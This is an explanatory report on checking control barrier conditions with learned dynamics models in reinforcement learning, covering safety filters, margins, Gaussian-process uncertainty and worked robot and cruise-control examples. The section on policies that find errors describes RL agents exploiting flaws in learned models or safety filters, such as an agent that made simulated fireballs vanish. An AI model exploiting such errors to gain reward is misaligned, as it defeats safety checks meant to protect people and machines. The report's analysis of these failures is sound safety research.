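# Checking barrier conditions with learned dynamics models in reinforcement learning

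## What a barrier condition is and why it needs a dynamics model

A barrier condition is a test that a controller applies to an action before taking it. The controller compares how safe the system is now with how safe it would be just after the action, and rejects the action if safety would fall too fast. A system that starts in a safe state and passes the test at every step stays safe. Control engineers developed the idea for machines whose equations of motion they could write down, such as cars and walking robots. Reinforcement learning researchers now also use it for machines whose behaviour a program must partly learn from data. The test is vulnerable there because the controller relies on a learned model to predict how safe the system will be just after the action, and that model may be wrong.

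### Average safety and safety at every step

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of the system (for example, a robot's position and speed), takes an action such as a motor command, and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the policy, the rule that maps states to actions, to maximize the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024) explain in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that never tries unfamiliar actions can get stuck with a mediocre policy, but some unfamiliar actions are dangerous. A crash that would be harmless in a simulator can break a real robot or hurt someone.

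One remedy is to assign a cost to bad events and cap the expected total, which makes the problem a constrained Markov decision process. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) gives total energy consumption as an example of a quantity that suits such a cap. A cap works poorly for collisions because it still allows some of them. If each crash has a cost of 1 and the cap is 0.01 per trip, a policy that crashes ten times in a thousand trips satisfies the constraint.

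*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) treats as a separate problem the case where the cost of every step must stay under a limit, rather than the average over episodes or time. One of its examples is a robot that may let go of a glass only when the glass is on a stable surface. *FISAR* (2020) shows that a limit on the total cost can imitate such a constraint only when each step's cost is 0 or 1, the sum is undiscounted over a finite number of steps, and the limit is zero. Barrier conditions address the per-step problem directly, and can do so both during and after training.

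### The condition in discrete time

A warehouse robot drives straight at a wall and must stay at least 2 metres from it. Its state x is the distance to the wall in metres. The safe set contains every state with x ≥ 2, and the function h(x) = x − 2 is positive inside this set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Any function with this property can serve as a barrier function if the controller can also keep its value from falling too fast. The goal is forward invariance, which means that a system starting in the set never leaves it.

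In discrete time, where the controller acts once per step, the barrier condition is

h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η) h(xₖ), with 0 < η ≤ 1.

Here xₖ is the state at step k, and xₖ₊₁ = F(xₖ, uₖ) is the next state after the controller applies the action uₖ. The function F is the dynamics. It appears on the left-hand side, so evaluating that side in advance requires predicting the next state.

The number η sets the largest fraction of h that the system may lose in one step. Suppose the robot is 10 metres from the wall, so h = 8, and its action u is its speed towards the wall in metres per second, held for one second. The next value of h is 8 − u. With η = 0.25 the condition becomes 8 − u ≥ 6, so the robot may approach at no more than 2 metres per second. At that speed, h falls to 6 and the limit for the next step is 1.5 metres per second. Smaller values of η are stricter, as *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion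 Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains, and keep the state further from the edge of the safe set. With η = 1 the condition only requires the next state to be safe.

Forward invariance follows by induction. Suppose h(xₖ) ≥ 0 at some step. Since 1 − η is never negative, h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η) h(xₖ) ≥ 0, and the next state is safe too. If the first state is safe, then so is the second, and so on without end. Chaining the inequalities gives a little more:

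h(xₖ) ≥ (1 − η)ᵏ h(x₀).

In *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) explain that h can decay no faster than the geometric sequence on the right, which never drops below zero. (They write α for 1 − η, so larger values of α are stricter.) *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions* (2019) notes that a condition tested only at the edge of the safe set does not give invariance in discrete time. A system that moves in jumps can pass from well inside the set to outside without landing on the edge.

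The induction relies on two assumptions that are easy to overlook. The inequality must hold for the state the real system reaches, even if the model predicted a different one, and every state along the way must have an action that satisfies the inequality.

The second requirement can fail even with perfect knowledge of the dynamics. Suppose the robot has speed v, its action is an acceleration, and its brakes can slow it by at most 1 metre per second every second. At 6 metres from the wall and 4 metres per second, h = x − 2 is 4, well above zero. But the robot needs v²/2 = 8 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall whatever the controller does. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of case, a vehicle closing on an obstacle too fast to stop, to explain why a controller usually has to protect a smaller set than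 the one the user specified. For the robot, h = x − 2 − v²/2 works while it drives towards the wall. States from which it cannot stop in time now have negative h, and full braking holds h constant, so a permitted action always exists. But the dynamics now enter a second time, because h itself depends on the strength of the brakes and will be wrong if they wear.

### The condition in continuous time

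The continuous form is older. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace it to the 1940s, when the mathematician Mitio Nagumo proved that a set with a smooth edge is invariant exactly when h does not decrease at the edge. Later authors wanted a condition for the interior as well, because a controller needs some instruction before it reaches the edge, and several of them simply forbade h to decrease anywhere. That is safe but far too strict, since the robot could then never approach the wall at all. The modern condition lets h fall, at a rate that shrinks to zero as h does:

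dh/dt ≥ −γ(h),

where γ is a continuous, strictly increasing function with γ(0) = 0. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, proved that, for closed and bounded safe sets and under mild conditions, this loses nothing: whenever a set is invariant, some γ makes the inequality true on it. The definition has hardly moved since, and *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) still uses it.

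Most work assumes control-affine dynamics, dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, in which the action enters linearly. Many robots and vehicles fit this form. By the chain rule,

dh/dt = ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u.

The first term is the drift part, the change in h that happens whatever the controller does. The second is the action part. Papers often write them as L_f h and L_g h u. For the robot with speed as its action, the drift part is zero and the action part is −u. If the floor sloped and carried the robot towards the wall at half a metre per second, the drift part would be −0.5. The drift part depends on f and the action part depends on g, so an error in either piece of the dynamics model can make the test give the wrong answer. If the action part is zero, as it is for h = x − 2 when the action is an acceleration, the test admits either every action or none.

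When γ(h) = γh for a constant γ, the continuous condition implies the discrete one. It gives h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), which over a sampling interval Δt is the discrete condition with 1 − η = e^(−γΔt). This holds only if the controller enforces the continuous inequality throughout the interval, since checking it only at the sampling instants does not guarantee it between them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the discrete form especially natural for reinforcement learning, where the agent already acts in sampled time.

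Many papers turn the sign around. They use a safety index φ, which in the simplest case is just −h, so that the system is safe where φ ≤ 0 and larger values mean more danger. Wei and Liu (2019), in *Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions*, showed that methods built on potential functions, safety indices and barrier functions share one structure: each picks actions that keep a scalar measure of danger low. The accompanying condition often differs slightly from the one above. In Wei and Liu (2021), in *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models*, it is

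φ(xₖ₊₁) ≤ max{0, φ(xₖ) − c},

where c is a fixed positive amount per step. From a safe state, the system may go to any other safe state, which is the barrier condition with η = 1. From an unsafe state, φ must fall by at least c per step until it reaches zero, so the system is back in the safe set after at most φ(x₀)/c steps, rounded up.

### The safety filter

A test that only rejects actions leaves the robot with nothing to do. A safety filter replaces a rejected action with the nearest one that passes. If π(x) is the action that the policy outputs in state x, the filter solves

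minimize ‖u − π(x)‖² subject to ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −γ(h(x)).

This is a quadratic program: the objective is quadratic in u and the constraint is linear in u. Standard solvers handle such programs fast enough to run at every control step, and limits on the motors can go in as further linear constraints. Without such limits there is a formula. Write b for ∇h(x)·g(x) and c for ∇h(x)·f(x) + γ(h(x)), so that the constraint reads bu + c ≥ 0. If bπ(x) + c ≥ 0, the filter leaves the action alone. Otherwise it returns

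u = π(x) − [(bπ(x) + c)/‖b‖²] bᵀ,

which moves the action straight to the edge of the permitted region and no further. For the robot at 10 metres with γ(h) = 0.25h, b = −1 and c = 2. A policy that outputs 5 metres per second gets 2 instead, and a policy that outputs 1 gets 1. The user never supplies a safe action; the filter computes it from f, g and h. So a wrong f or g can lead the filter to wave through an unsafe action, or to replace a harmless one with something worse.

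The discrete condition is less convenient because u appears inside h(F(x, u)), which need not be convex or concave in u. Agrawal and Sreenath (2017) extended this kind of barrier function to discrete time in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems* and found that the filter becomes a general nonlinear program. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, recovered the quadratic program by restricting h to affine functions and assuming control-affine dynamics. A neural network that takes state and action together as input generally lacks this structure, so the permitted actions may form a non-convex region. This is one reason the choice of model class matters so much to the methods that use the model.

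Most methods in the literature use a dynamics model to predict what an action will do, then check the barrier condition against that prediction. Zhao, He and colleagues call their implicit safe set algorithm model-free, and it needs no equations for the dynamics. However, it does query a function that returns the next state for any given state and action, such as a simulator or a trained neural network, and for the purposes of this report that function is a dynamics model. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) goes further, with a method based on adversarial reinforcement learning that needs no explicit dynamics either to build the barrier function or to evaluate the constraint.

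### Nominal model, residual and margin

Engineers rarely start from nothing. They have an approximate model, the nominal model, which might be a textbook robot without friction. Cheng and colleagues write the true dynamics as

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ) + g(xₖ)uₖ + d(xₖ),

where f and g form the nominal model and d is the unknown rest, the residual. Each step of experience gives one measurement of it: subtract the nominal prediction from the state that the system reached. Learning the residual takes less data than learning everything from scratch if the nominal model is any good, though nothing in the method guarantees that it is.

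The residual d above depends on the state alone. That covers the sloping floor, which shifts the robot by the same amount whatever it does. It does not cover oversized wheels that carry the robot 10 per cent further than commanded, because that error grows with the action. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, allow for both. They also define the residual differently, as the error in dh/dt instead of the error in the state:

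Δ(x, u) = (true drift part − nominal drift part) + (true action part − nominal action part).

Δ is a single number however many dimensions the state has, which makes the regression problem smaller. But changing h means learning Δ again.

A learned residual is still an estimate. The usual response is to subtract a margin m(x, u) from the predicted barrier value before comparing:

h(predicted xₖ₊₁) − m(xₖ, uₖ) ≥ (1 − η) h(xₖ).

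If the predicted value of h never exceeds the true value by more than m, then any action that satisfies this tightened barrier condition also satisfies the original one on the real system, so the induction still holds. For the robot at 10 metres, a margin of 0.5 lowers the speed limit from 2 to 1.5 metres per second, exactly enough to offset the unmodelled slope. Cheng and colleagues take their margin from the standard deviation of a Gaussian process, a regression method that returns an uncertainty with each prediction.

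However large the margin on the prediction, the tightened condition protects the system only if h is a valid barrier function for the true dynamics, meaning that some action always satisfies the original condition under those dynamics. Authors usually assume this. Castañeda and colleagues design h on the nominal model and assume that it is also valid for the real system. They justify this for systems that a suitable choice of input can make linear, provided that the nominal model has the same degree of actuation as the real machine. *Multimodal Safe Control for Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) takes its safety index as given, on the grounds that designing one for an arbitrary system is hard. Wei and Liu construct theirs by a computer search that comes with a proof, but the proof covers only the neural network's dynamics, not those of the machine that the network models. Cheng and colleagues'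 definition of a valid h contains the unknown d, so nobody could check whether h is valid before collecting the data.

If the assumption holds, the remaining questions are how large the margin m must be for a given kind of model and amount of data, what a passed check then guarantees for one step and for a whole training run, and whether any action still passes. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, point out that barrier quadratic programs can have no solution when safety constraints conflict with motor limits. A margin makes this more likely. At 3 metres from the wall, with η = 0.25 and a margin of 0.5, the robot's tightened condition is 1 − u − 0.5 ≥ 0.75, or u ≤ −0.25. A robot that can't reverse has no permitted action there, not even standing still.

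## How model error turns a passed check into an unsafe action

A safety filter checks the predicted change in the barrier function h against a lower limit. If the prediction is too high, an action can pass the check and still violate the limit on the real machine. The danger depends on how much model error affects the prediction, and this effect tends to be largest when the filter makes its largest changes to the action.

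### Two parts of the error

Write f̃ and g̃ for the nominal model and f and g for the true dynamics. The residual Δ, the error in the predicted rate of change of h, is then

Δ(x, u) = ∇h(x)·(f(x) − f̃(x)) + ∇h(x)·(g(x) − g̃(x))u.

The first term depends only on the state, while the second is multiplied by the action. *Episodic Learning for Safe Bipedal Locomotion with Control Barrier Functions* (2021) calls Δ the projected disturbance, because only the part of the model error along ∇h affects the barrier condition. For example, a fault that makes the warehouse robot slide parallel to the wall does not change h.

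Errors in the action term cause larger shortfalls when the filter makes larger corrections. Suppose the action is a single number, the model estimates its effect on dh/dt as b̃ per unit, and the true effect is b. To raise dh/dt by an amount r, the filter applies the correction r/b̃. The actual increase is (b/b̃)r, which falls short by (1 − b/b̃)r. If the system responds half as strongly as the model predicts, every correction achieves only half the intended increase, so an emergency stop falls short by more than a small adjustment does. If b and b̃ have opposite signs, the correction pushes the system towards danger.

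In discrete time, the error is h(F(x, u)) − h(F̂(x, u)), where F gives the real next state and F̂ gives the model's prediction. The error is at most L times the distance between these two states, where L is the most h can change per unit of change in the state. A neural network that takes state and action together need not split into two terms, but its error can still grow with the size of the action.

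### A car that is heavier than its model

Castañeda and colleagues simulate an adaptive cruise controller that makes the problem easy to see. A car drives at speed v, a distance z behind another car that holds 14 metres per second. The action u is the force at the wheels in newtons, negative for braking. With mass m and rolling resistance R(v),

dv/dt = (u − R(v))/m and dz/dt = 14 − v.

The car must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the one in front, so h = z − 1.8v, and

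dh/dt = 14 − v + 1.8(R(v) − u)/m.

The nominal model uses a mass of 1,650 kg and a resistance of R(v) = 0.1 + 5v + 0.25v². The real car has twice the mass (3,300 kg) and twice the resistance.

Take the moment when the car is doing 20 metres per second with a gap of 36 metres. Then h = 0, and the barrier condition requires dh/dt ≥ 0. The nominal resistance is about 200 newtons, so the filter needs −6 + 1.8(200 − u)/1650 ≥ 0, which means u ≤ −5,300. According to the model, 5,300 newtons of braking is just enough. On the real car the same force gives

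dh/dt = −6 + 1.8(400 + 5300)/3300 ≈ −2.9.

The action passed the check, but h then falls at about 2.9 metres per second. Holding h at zero would have taken a force of about 10,600 newtons.

Doubling both R and m leaves R/m unchanged, so the two resistance terms cancel and the state-dependent part of the error is zero. The remaining error is Δ = 1.8u/3300. The model is exactly right when the wheels apply no force, too pessimistic when the car accelerates (Δ is positive), and too optimistic only when the car brakes. Tests run only while the car was coasting or speeding up would not reveal this unsafe error.

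In the simulation, the car's target speed is 24 metres per second, and the controller built on the nominal model violates the distance constraint after about seven seconds. The function h did not cause the violation, because the wheel force has no limit and a filter with the true equations could always brake hard enough. Castañeda and colleagues then repaired the controller with a learned margin.

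Model error also leads to unsafe actions on hardware. *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) describes a physical Segway whose barrier function limited how far and how fast it could tip. When the controller enforced this constraint using only the nominal model, the Segway still violated it.

### How far a bounded error lets the system stray

A small error need not end in disaster. Suppose the real system misses the discrete barrier condition by at most ε at every step:

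h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η)h(xₖ) − ε.

Add ε/η to both sides. Since ε/η − ε = (1 − η)ε/η, the inequality becomes

h(xₖ₊₁) + ε/η ≥ (1 − η)(h(xₖ) + ε/η).

This is the original condition with h + ε/η in place of h. The set where h ≥ −ε/η is forward invariant by the same induction as before, so the system may leave the safe set, but only by a bounded amount.

With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the lower bound on h is −0.2, ten times the error of a single step. Starting from h = 0, the worst case is −0.02 after one step, about −0.13 after ten and almost −0.2 after fifty. It falls no further because at h = −0.2 the barrier condition requires h to rise by 0.02 per step, and the worst-case error cancels that rise. A smaller η keeps the system further from the safety boundary when the model is accurate, but it also weakens the recovery, so the same error can push h further below zero.

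If ε is known in advance, the user can specify a safe set smaller by ε/η, so that the enlarged set is the one they wanted. This gives the same inequality as subtracting a margin of ε from the predicted value of h.

The continuous-time version appeared earlier, in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018), which derived an enlarged invariant set for systems with bounded disturbances. If dh/dt is always at least −γh − δ, where γ is a constant, the enlarged set is h ≥ −δ/γ. *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety* (2020) applied this idea to learned models, where the enlarged set gets closer to the original as the model predicts dh/dt more accurately.

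How reassuring this is depends first on what lies just outside the safe set. A state with h = −0.2 is harmless if the boundary h = 0 is 2 metres from the wall, but it is a crash if the boundary is the wall itself.

The proof also requires the bound ε to hold on the whole enlarged set, including the states outside the original set. Cheng and colleagues state this requirement explicitly in their version of the result, where ε is the slack that their optimization program allows when no action passes the check.

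In the cruise controller, the model error grows as the filter brakes harder, so the error at h = 0 underestimates how far h can fall. Take γ(h) = h as an example, with the car at 20 metres per second. The shortfall at h = 0 is 2.9, and if it stayed constant, h would never go below −2.9. But at h = −2.9 the filter brakes with about 8,000 newtons instead of 5,300, to make h rise at 2.9 metres per second. The error is proportional to the force and has grown to 4.3, so h still falls at about 1.4 metres per second. With the car still at 20 metres per second, h would stop falling only at about −5.8, twice as deep as that limit.

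Learned models also have little data from outside the safe set, because the system has rarely been there if earlier controllers worked. The model's error may therefore be largest where the argument needs it to stay below ε.

### When the barrier function inherits the error

So far h has been fixed and only the prediction has been wrong. Many methods learn h as well, and a learned dynamics model can then be used while training h or while running the filter. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) compared these two uses.

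Tayal and colleagues test their method on a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. It has to reach a goal without hitting a round obstacle in the middle of a square arena. The training data are 1,500 recorded drives from random starting points, with steering commands drawn uniformly at random. The main method learns h directly from the recorded transitions, without a dynamics model. Working backwards, it sets each state's value to the smaller of the state's current clearance from the obstacle and the value of the next state, with a discount and a weighting that favours the better recorded outcomes. The run-time filter still requires a model of how an action changes h, and Tayal and colleagues use either the true equations or a neural network fitted to the same data. They also train an alternative barrier function through the learned dynamics and run it with the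 same model.

| How h was learned | Dynamics at run time | Safe episodes (%) | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| From recorded transitions | True | 99.52 | 55.91 |
| From recorded transitions | Learned | 98.28 | 54.93 |
| From recorded transitions | Learned, half the training | 97.03 | 52.44 |
| From recorded transitions | Learned, a quarter of the training | 96.32 | 51.91 |
| Through learned dynamics | Learned | 94.64 | 46.40 |

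The third column gives the percentage of 500 test episodes that had no collision. Reward is higher the closer the vehicle is to the goal, and it stops accumulating after a collision, so the last column also partly measures safety.

The differences are clearer in the collision rates. With the true equations at run time, 0.48 per cent of episodes ended in a collision, compared with 1.72 per cent with the learned equations and 5.36 per cent with a barrier function trained through the learned model. Even the crudest run-time model, which had a quarter of the training, had a lower rate than that barrier function, at 3.68 per cent.

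A prediction error at run time doesn't carry over to the next step, because the filter measures the real state again before predicting one step ahead. An error in training stays in the barrier function h. If failure is unavoidable from a state but the model predicts that the state leads somewhere safe, training gives it a high value. The states that lead to it then get high values too, as do the states that lead to those.

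Choosing the action with the highest predicted value makes model error more harmful, because it favors actions whose values the model overestimates. Suppose ten actions all lead to states with a true value of −0.1, and the model's errors range from −0.2 to +0.2. The highest of the ten predicted values may well be close to +0.1, and training will then record the state as safe.

Tayal and colleagues give a related explanation, which is that training through a model can evaluate actions that the data do not cover, where the model's predictions have no basis. This is a danger in general, but the explanation fits this experiment poorly because the recorded steering commands covered the whole permitted range.

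Compounding errors are the more likely cause, but the comparison can't confirm this. The last row differs in both the training method and the source of the transitions, and no row shows results for the same kind of barrier function trained through the true dynamics.

The vehicle is also an easy case for run-time models because its steering has the same effect in every state, which makes the action part of the dynamics simple to learn. A further test added random noise of up to 20 per cent to the filter's steering commands, and the share of safe episodes barely changed, at 97.94 per cent. Tayal and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness to model error, but noise with a mean of zero pushes the vehicle both ways and largely cancels out over many steps, whereas the error in the heavy car pushes the same way every time it brakes.

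Experiments with camera images show more directly how a safety check inherits a model's errors. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model, a neural network that compresses images into a compact state and predicts how that state will change. They then used it to learn a safety value based on reachability analysis, a method related to barrier functions that determines whether any sequence of actions can avoid failure. In one example, the training data contained no drives into a certain forbidden region, and the model predicted that a car entering it would jump back out to a safe place. Any value learned from such predictions will treat the region as survivable. In a simulated task where a robot arm pulls the middle block from a stack of three, a filter of this kind reduced failures only from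 41 to 30 per cent.

Comparing the value function with the model does not reveal the model's error, since both contain it. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 simulated drives, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. One existing filter becomes more conservative when its safety value disagrees with the value implied by the next state. This disagreement stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, and the car crashed. The world model's prediction of the next observation was visibly wrong as soon as the car entered the zone.

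### Policies that find the errors

A filter's error rate on random test data can understate the danger, because a reinforcement learning policy does not visit states at random. If a filter is wrong in 1 per cent of states, a policy whose choices are unrelated to those errors will encounter them about 1 per cent of the time, but if the wrongly permitted actions earn more reward, training will make the policy choose them more often.

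The heavy car could produce this effect. Its filter overestimates how well the car can brake, so it lets the car approach the one in front too fast. A policy rewarded for speed would gain from approaching fast and leaving the braking to the filter. Whether it learns to do so depends on how following too closely affects its reward. Nothing in the reward discourages this behavior if it carries no penalty, but frequent crashes that end the episode early would give the policy an incentive to keep its distance.

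*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) shows that a policy trained behind a safety filter converges to the best safe policy if the filter prevents every violation and is permissive enough, meaning that it does not block safe actions needlessly. An over-cautious filter can also prevent every violation, but it can lower the reward that the policy can reach. With a faulty filter, the same learning process would search for the best policy among those the filter allows, including unsafe ones. This last point is an inference from the theorem, and the paper does not test it.

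*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018) gives direct evidence that policies exploit errors when they train entirely inside a learned model. Its agent learned to dodge monsters' fireballs in a neural network's imitation of a video game. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing and made fireballs vanish as they formed. A policy like this fails in the real game. But the agent had no barrier check, and it received no reward from the real game during this training. A policy that trains on a real machine behind a filter gets real rewards, so it can benefit from the filter's mistakes but not from successes that occur only in the model.

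Theory supports the general concern about model error but does not show how often it leads to unsafe actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy has a higher total reward than another under the model but a lower one under the true dynamics. For problems with finitely many states and actions, it proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable once the set of possible policies is large enough. The proof does not show that a learning algorithm will find a reversal, and it does not cover barrier checks. For cases where small reversals are tolerable, the paper also derives a planning horizon within which larger ones cannot occur.

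Short planning horizons may explain why some studies find little exploitation of model error. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns for a policy that optimizes its actions through a learned model. On one task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, the gap was small over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests that the policy had little opportunity to exploit model errors because it looked only a few steps ahead and replanned at every step.

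The closest test to a barrier check is in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026), where a planner must satisfy a learned barrier condition at every predicted step. Younger warns that optimizers find inputs for which a model has "hallucinated large returns or complete safety". If exploiting these errors were the main problem, a planner that follows the model's gradients should do worse than one that samples action sequences and keeps the best. In the main comparison, the gradient-based planner had slightly fewer violations when it started from a sampled plan, though the difference was not significant. Without that start it was much less safe, but this may be because it settled on poor plans near a poor starting point, rather than because it exploited model errors.

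Exploitation of learned models is well documented, but it remains only a plausible conjecture that a policy trained behind a barrier filter learns to exploit the filter. A fairly simple experiment could test this by measuring how often the filter wrongly passes an action in the states the trained policy visits, and comparing that with the rate for a policy that explores the same region without seeking reward.

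## Gaussian-process margins

A margin should be large where the model has little data and small where it has plenty. Gaussian process regression suits safety filters because each prediction comes with a standard deviation that behaves this way, and a multiple of that standard deviation can serve as the margin. Choosing the multiple is difficult because a proof that several papers rely on requires a value about two hundred times the customary 2.

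### Regression with a Gaussian process

Suppose the warehouse floor slopes by an amount that varies from place to place. At distance x from the wall, the slope adds an unknown Δ(x) to the predicted rate dh/dt. A Gaussian process (GP) begins with a guess made before any data arrive, the prior. At every x, Δ(x) has a normal distribution around zero, and values at neighbouring places are correlated. A function called the kernel sets the correlation. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

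k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)).

The number s is the typical size of Δ. The length scale ℓ sets how far apart two places must be before their values are nearly unrelated.

Now the robot takes measurements z₁, …, z_N at places x₁, …, x_N, each with noise of variance σₙ². The standard rules for conditioning normal distributions give the prediction at a new place x:

μ(x) = k_xᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ z

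σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k_xᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ k_x

Here z is the list of measurements, K is the N × N matrix with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ), and k_x is the list of values k(x, xⱼ). The mean μ is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance σ² is the prior variance minus the reduction due to the data.

Take s = 1 metre per second, ℓ = 1 metre and σₙ = 0.1, with a single measurement of −0.5 at 10 metres from the wall. The formulas then give:

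| Distance from the measured place (m) | Mean (m/s) | Standard deviation (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | −0.44 | 0.48 |
| 1 | −0.30 | 0.80 |
| 2 | −0.07 | 0.99 |
| 3 | −0.01 | 1.00 |

At 3 metres, the prediction has returned to the prior. A second measurement, 8 metres from the wall, would lower the standard deviation at 9 metres from 0.80 to 0.60.

The measured values z appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. With a fixed kernel, the standard deviation is therefore the same whether the measurements fit the model well or contradict it. The measurements can affect the standard deviation only through the choice of s, ℓ and σₙ. Most authors set these numbers by maximizing the marginal likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to the observed data.

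### The tightened condition

Write f̃ and g̃ for the nominal model, as before. If Δ depends only on the state, the tightened barrier condition is

∇h·f̃(x) + ∇h·g̃(x)u + μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ −γ(h(x)).

The mean μ corrects the nominal prediction, and βσ is the margin. With γ(h) = 0.25h and β = 2, the robot may approach the wall at up to 2 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 metres per second at 10 metres. At 9 metres, only one metre from its single measurement, it would have to back away to pass the test.

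When the filter runs, μ(x) and βσ(x) are fixed numbers, so the condition is still linear in u and the filter is still a quadratic program. Cheng and colleagues use a residual like this, which depends on x but not on u.

### Learning the full state or only the change in h

The regression can target the dynamics themselves or only their effect on h. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates*, chose the dynamics and fitted a separate GP to each of the n components of dx/dt. Their margin is

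L β √(σ₁² + … + σₙ²),

where σ₁ to σₙ are now the standard deviations of the n components and L is the steepest slope of h. This is safe but can be wasteful, because it counts errors that do not affect h. If the robot's speed has a standard deviation of 0.1 towards the wall and 0.3 parallel to it, the margin is 0.32β, although only the 0.1 matters. Weighting each component by the slope of h in that direction would remove the waste in this example.

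Castañeda and colleagues instead learn the scalar residual Δ, the error in dh/dt. At each step the program computes

z = [h(x(t + Δt)) − h(x(t))]/Δt − (nominal dh/dt)

and pairs the result with the action and the average of the two states. A drone with twelve state variables then needs one regression instead of twelve.

The scalar is specific to one h, but a program can recompute z for a new h from stored states without driving the robot again. If h bends sharply, Δ may vary sharply even when the error in the dynamics is simple. A scalar model of dh/dt also cannot predict where the robot will be several steps later, which a planner may need to know.

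### Uncertainty that grows with the action

When the residual depends on the action, the simplest approach is to feed x and u together into an ordinary kernel. The mean and standard deviation then become nonlinear functions of u, and the filter may lose its convexity. *Gaussian Process-based Min-norm Stabilizing Controller for Control-Affine Systems with Uncertain Input Effects* (2020) introduced the affine dot product kernel, which keeps the filter convex.

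The residual of a control-affine system has the form Δ(x, u) = a(x) + b(x)u. Put independent GP priors on a and b, with kernels k_a and k_b. For a single action, the covariance between Δ(x, u) and Δ(x′, u′) is then

k_a(x, x′) + u u′ k_b(x, x′).

With m actions, let y = (1, u₁, …, u_m) and give each entry its own kernel kᵢ. The covariance is then the sum of yᵢ yᵢ′ kᵢ(x, x′). The robot measures only the combined effect of a and b, and this kernel lets the regression divide that effect between them.

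For a new action, every entry of the covariance list k_x is linear in y. The mean is a weighted sum of those entries, so it is linear in y as well. The variance contains products of two such entries and is quadratic:

σ²(x, u) = yᵀ C(x) y, or σ(x, u) = ‖G(x) y‖,

where G is the matrix square root of C. The tightened condition becomes

β‖G(x) y‖ ≤ v(x) + w(x)u.

Here v collects the nominal drift, the state part of the learned correction and γ(h). The row vector w is the corrected effect of the actions on dh/dt. The left side is the length of a vector and the right side is linear, so this is a second-order cone constraint and the filter is a second-order cone program (SOCP). A solver can reliably find the best permitted action if there is one, but a large margin can rule out every action.

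For the robot at 10 metres, suppose the floor contributes a standard deviation of 0.1, and the wheels contribute another 0.1 for every metre per second of commanded speed. Ignoring any mean correction, the condition with β = 2 is

2 − u ≥ 2√(0.1² + 0.1²u²),

which permits speeds up to about 1.62 metres per second. With the floor's uncertainty alone, the limit would be 1.8.

The kernel also shows which data are missing. Suppose a and b each have a prior variance of 1 at some state, and the robot takes one almost noise-free measurement there with u = 1. The measurement determines a + b almost exactly, so the variance at u = 1 drops from 2 to nearly 0. The prediction at u = −1 depends on a − b, which still has a variance of 2. Similarly, data from a car that only accelerates can leave its braking as uncertain as before, and braking is where the heavy car's nominal model was dangerously optimistic.

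*Gaussian Process-based Min-norm Stabilizing Controller* tested the kernel on a simulated pendulum with a mass of 2 kilograms, twice the nominal value. Its constraint came from a Lyapunov function, which certifies stability instead of safety, but the algebra is the same. The SOCP controller behaved almost exactly like one that used the true equations. Castañeda and colleagues found the same for their cruise controller, which used 189 data points and kept the heavy car at a safe distance throughout.

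### A matrix-variate model of the dynamics

In *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics*, Dhiman, Khojasteh and colleagues (2020) learn the full f and g while keeping the amount of computation close to that of a scalar model. They put f and g side by side in one matrix with n rows and m + 1 columns. A general GP for this matrix can need a covariance table with n²(m + 1)² entries, which is 3,600 for a drone with twelve states and four motors. The matrix-variate GP assumes that the covariance is a product of two smaller tables, one for the rows and one for the columns, which have 144 and 25 entries for the drone.

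With A for the row table and P(x) for the column table after conditioning on the data, the variance of the predicted dh/dt is

(yᵀ P(x) y) · (∇hᵀ A ∇h).

This is again quadratic in the action, so the filter is still an SOCP. The barrier function appears only in the second factor, so a user can change it without repeating the regression. The number of operations in training scales as N³, compared with N³n³ for the general model.

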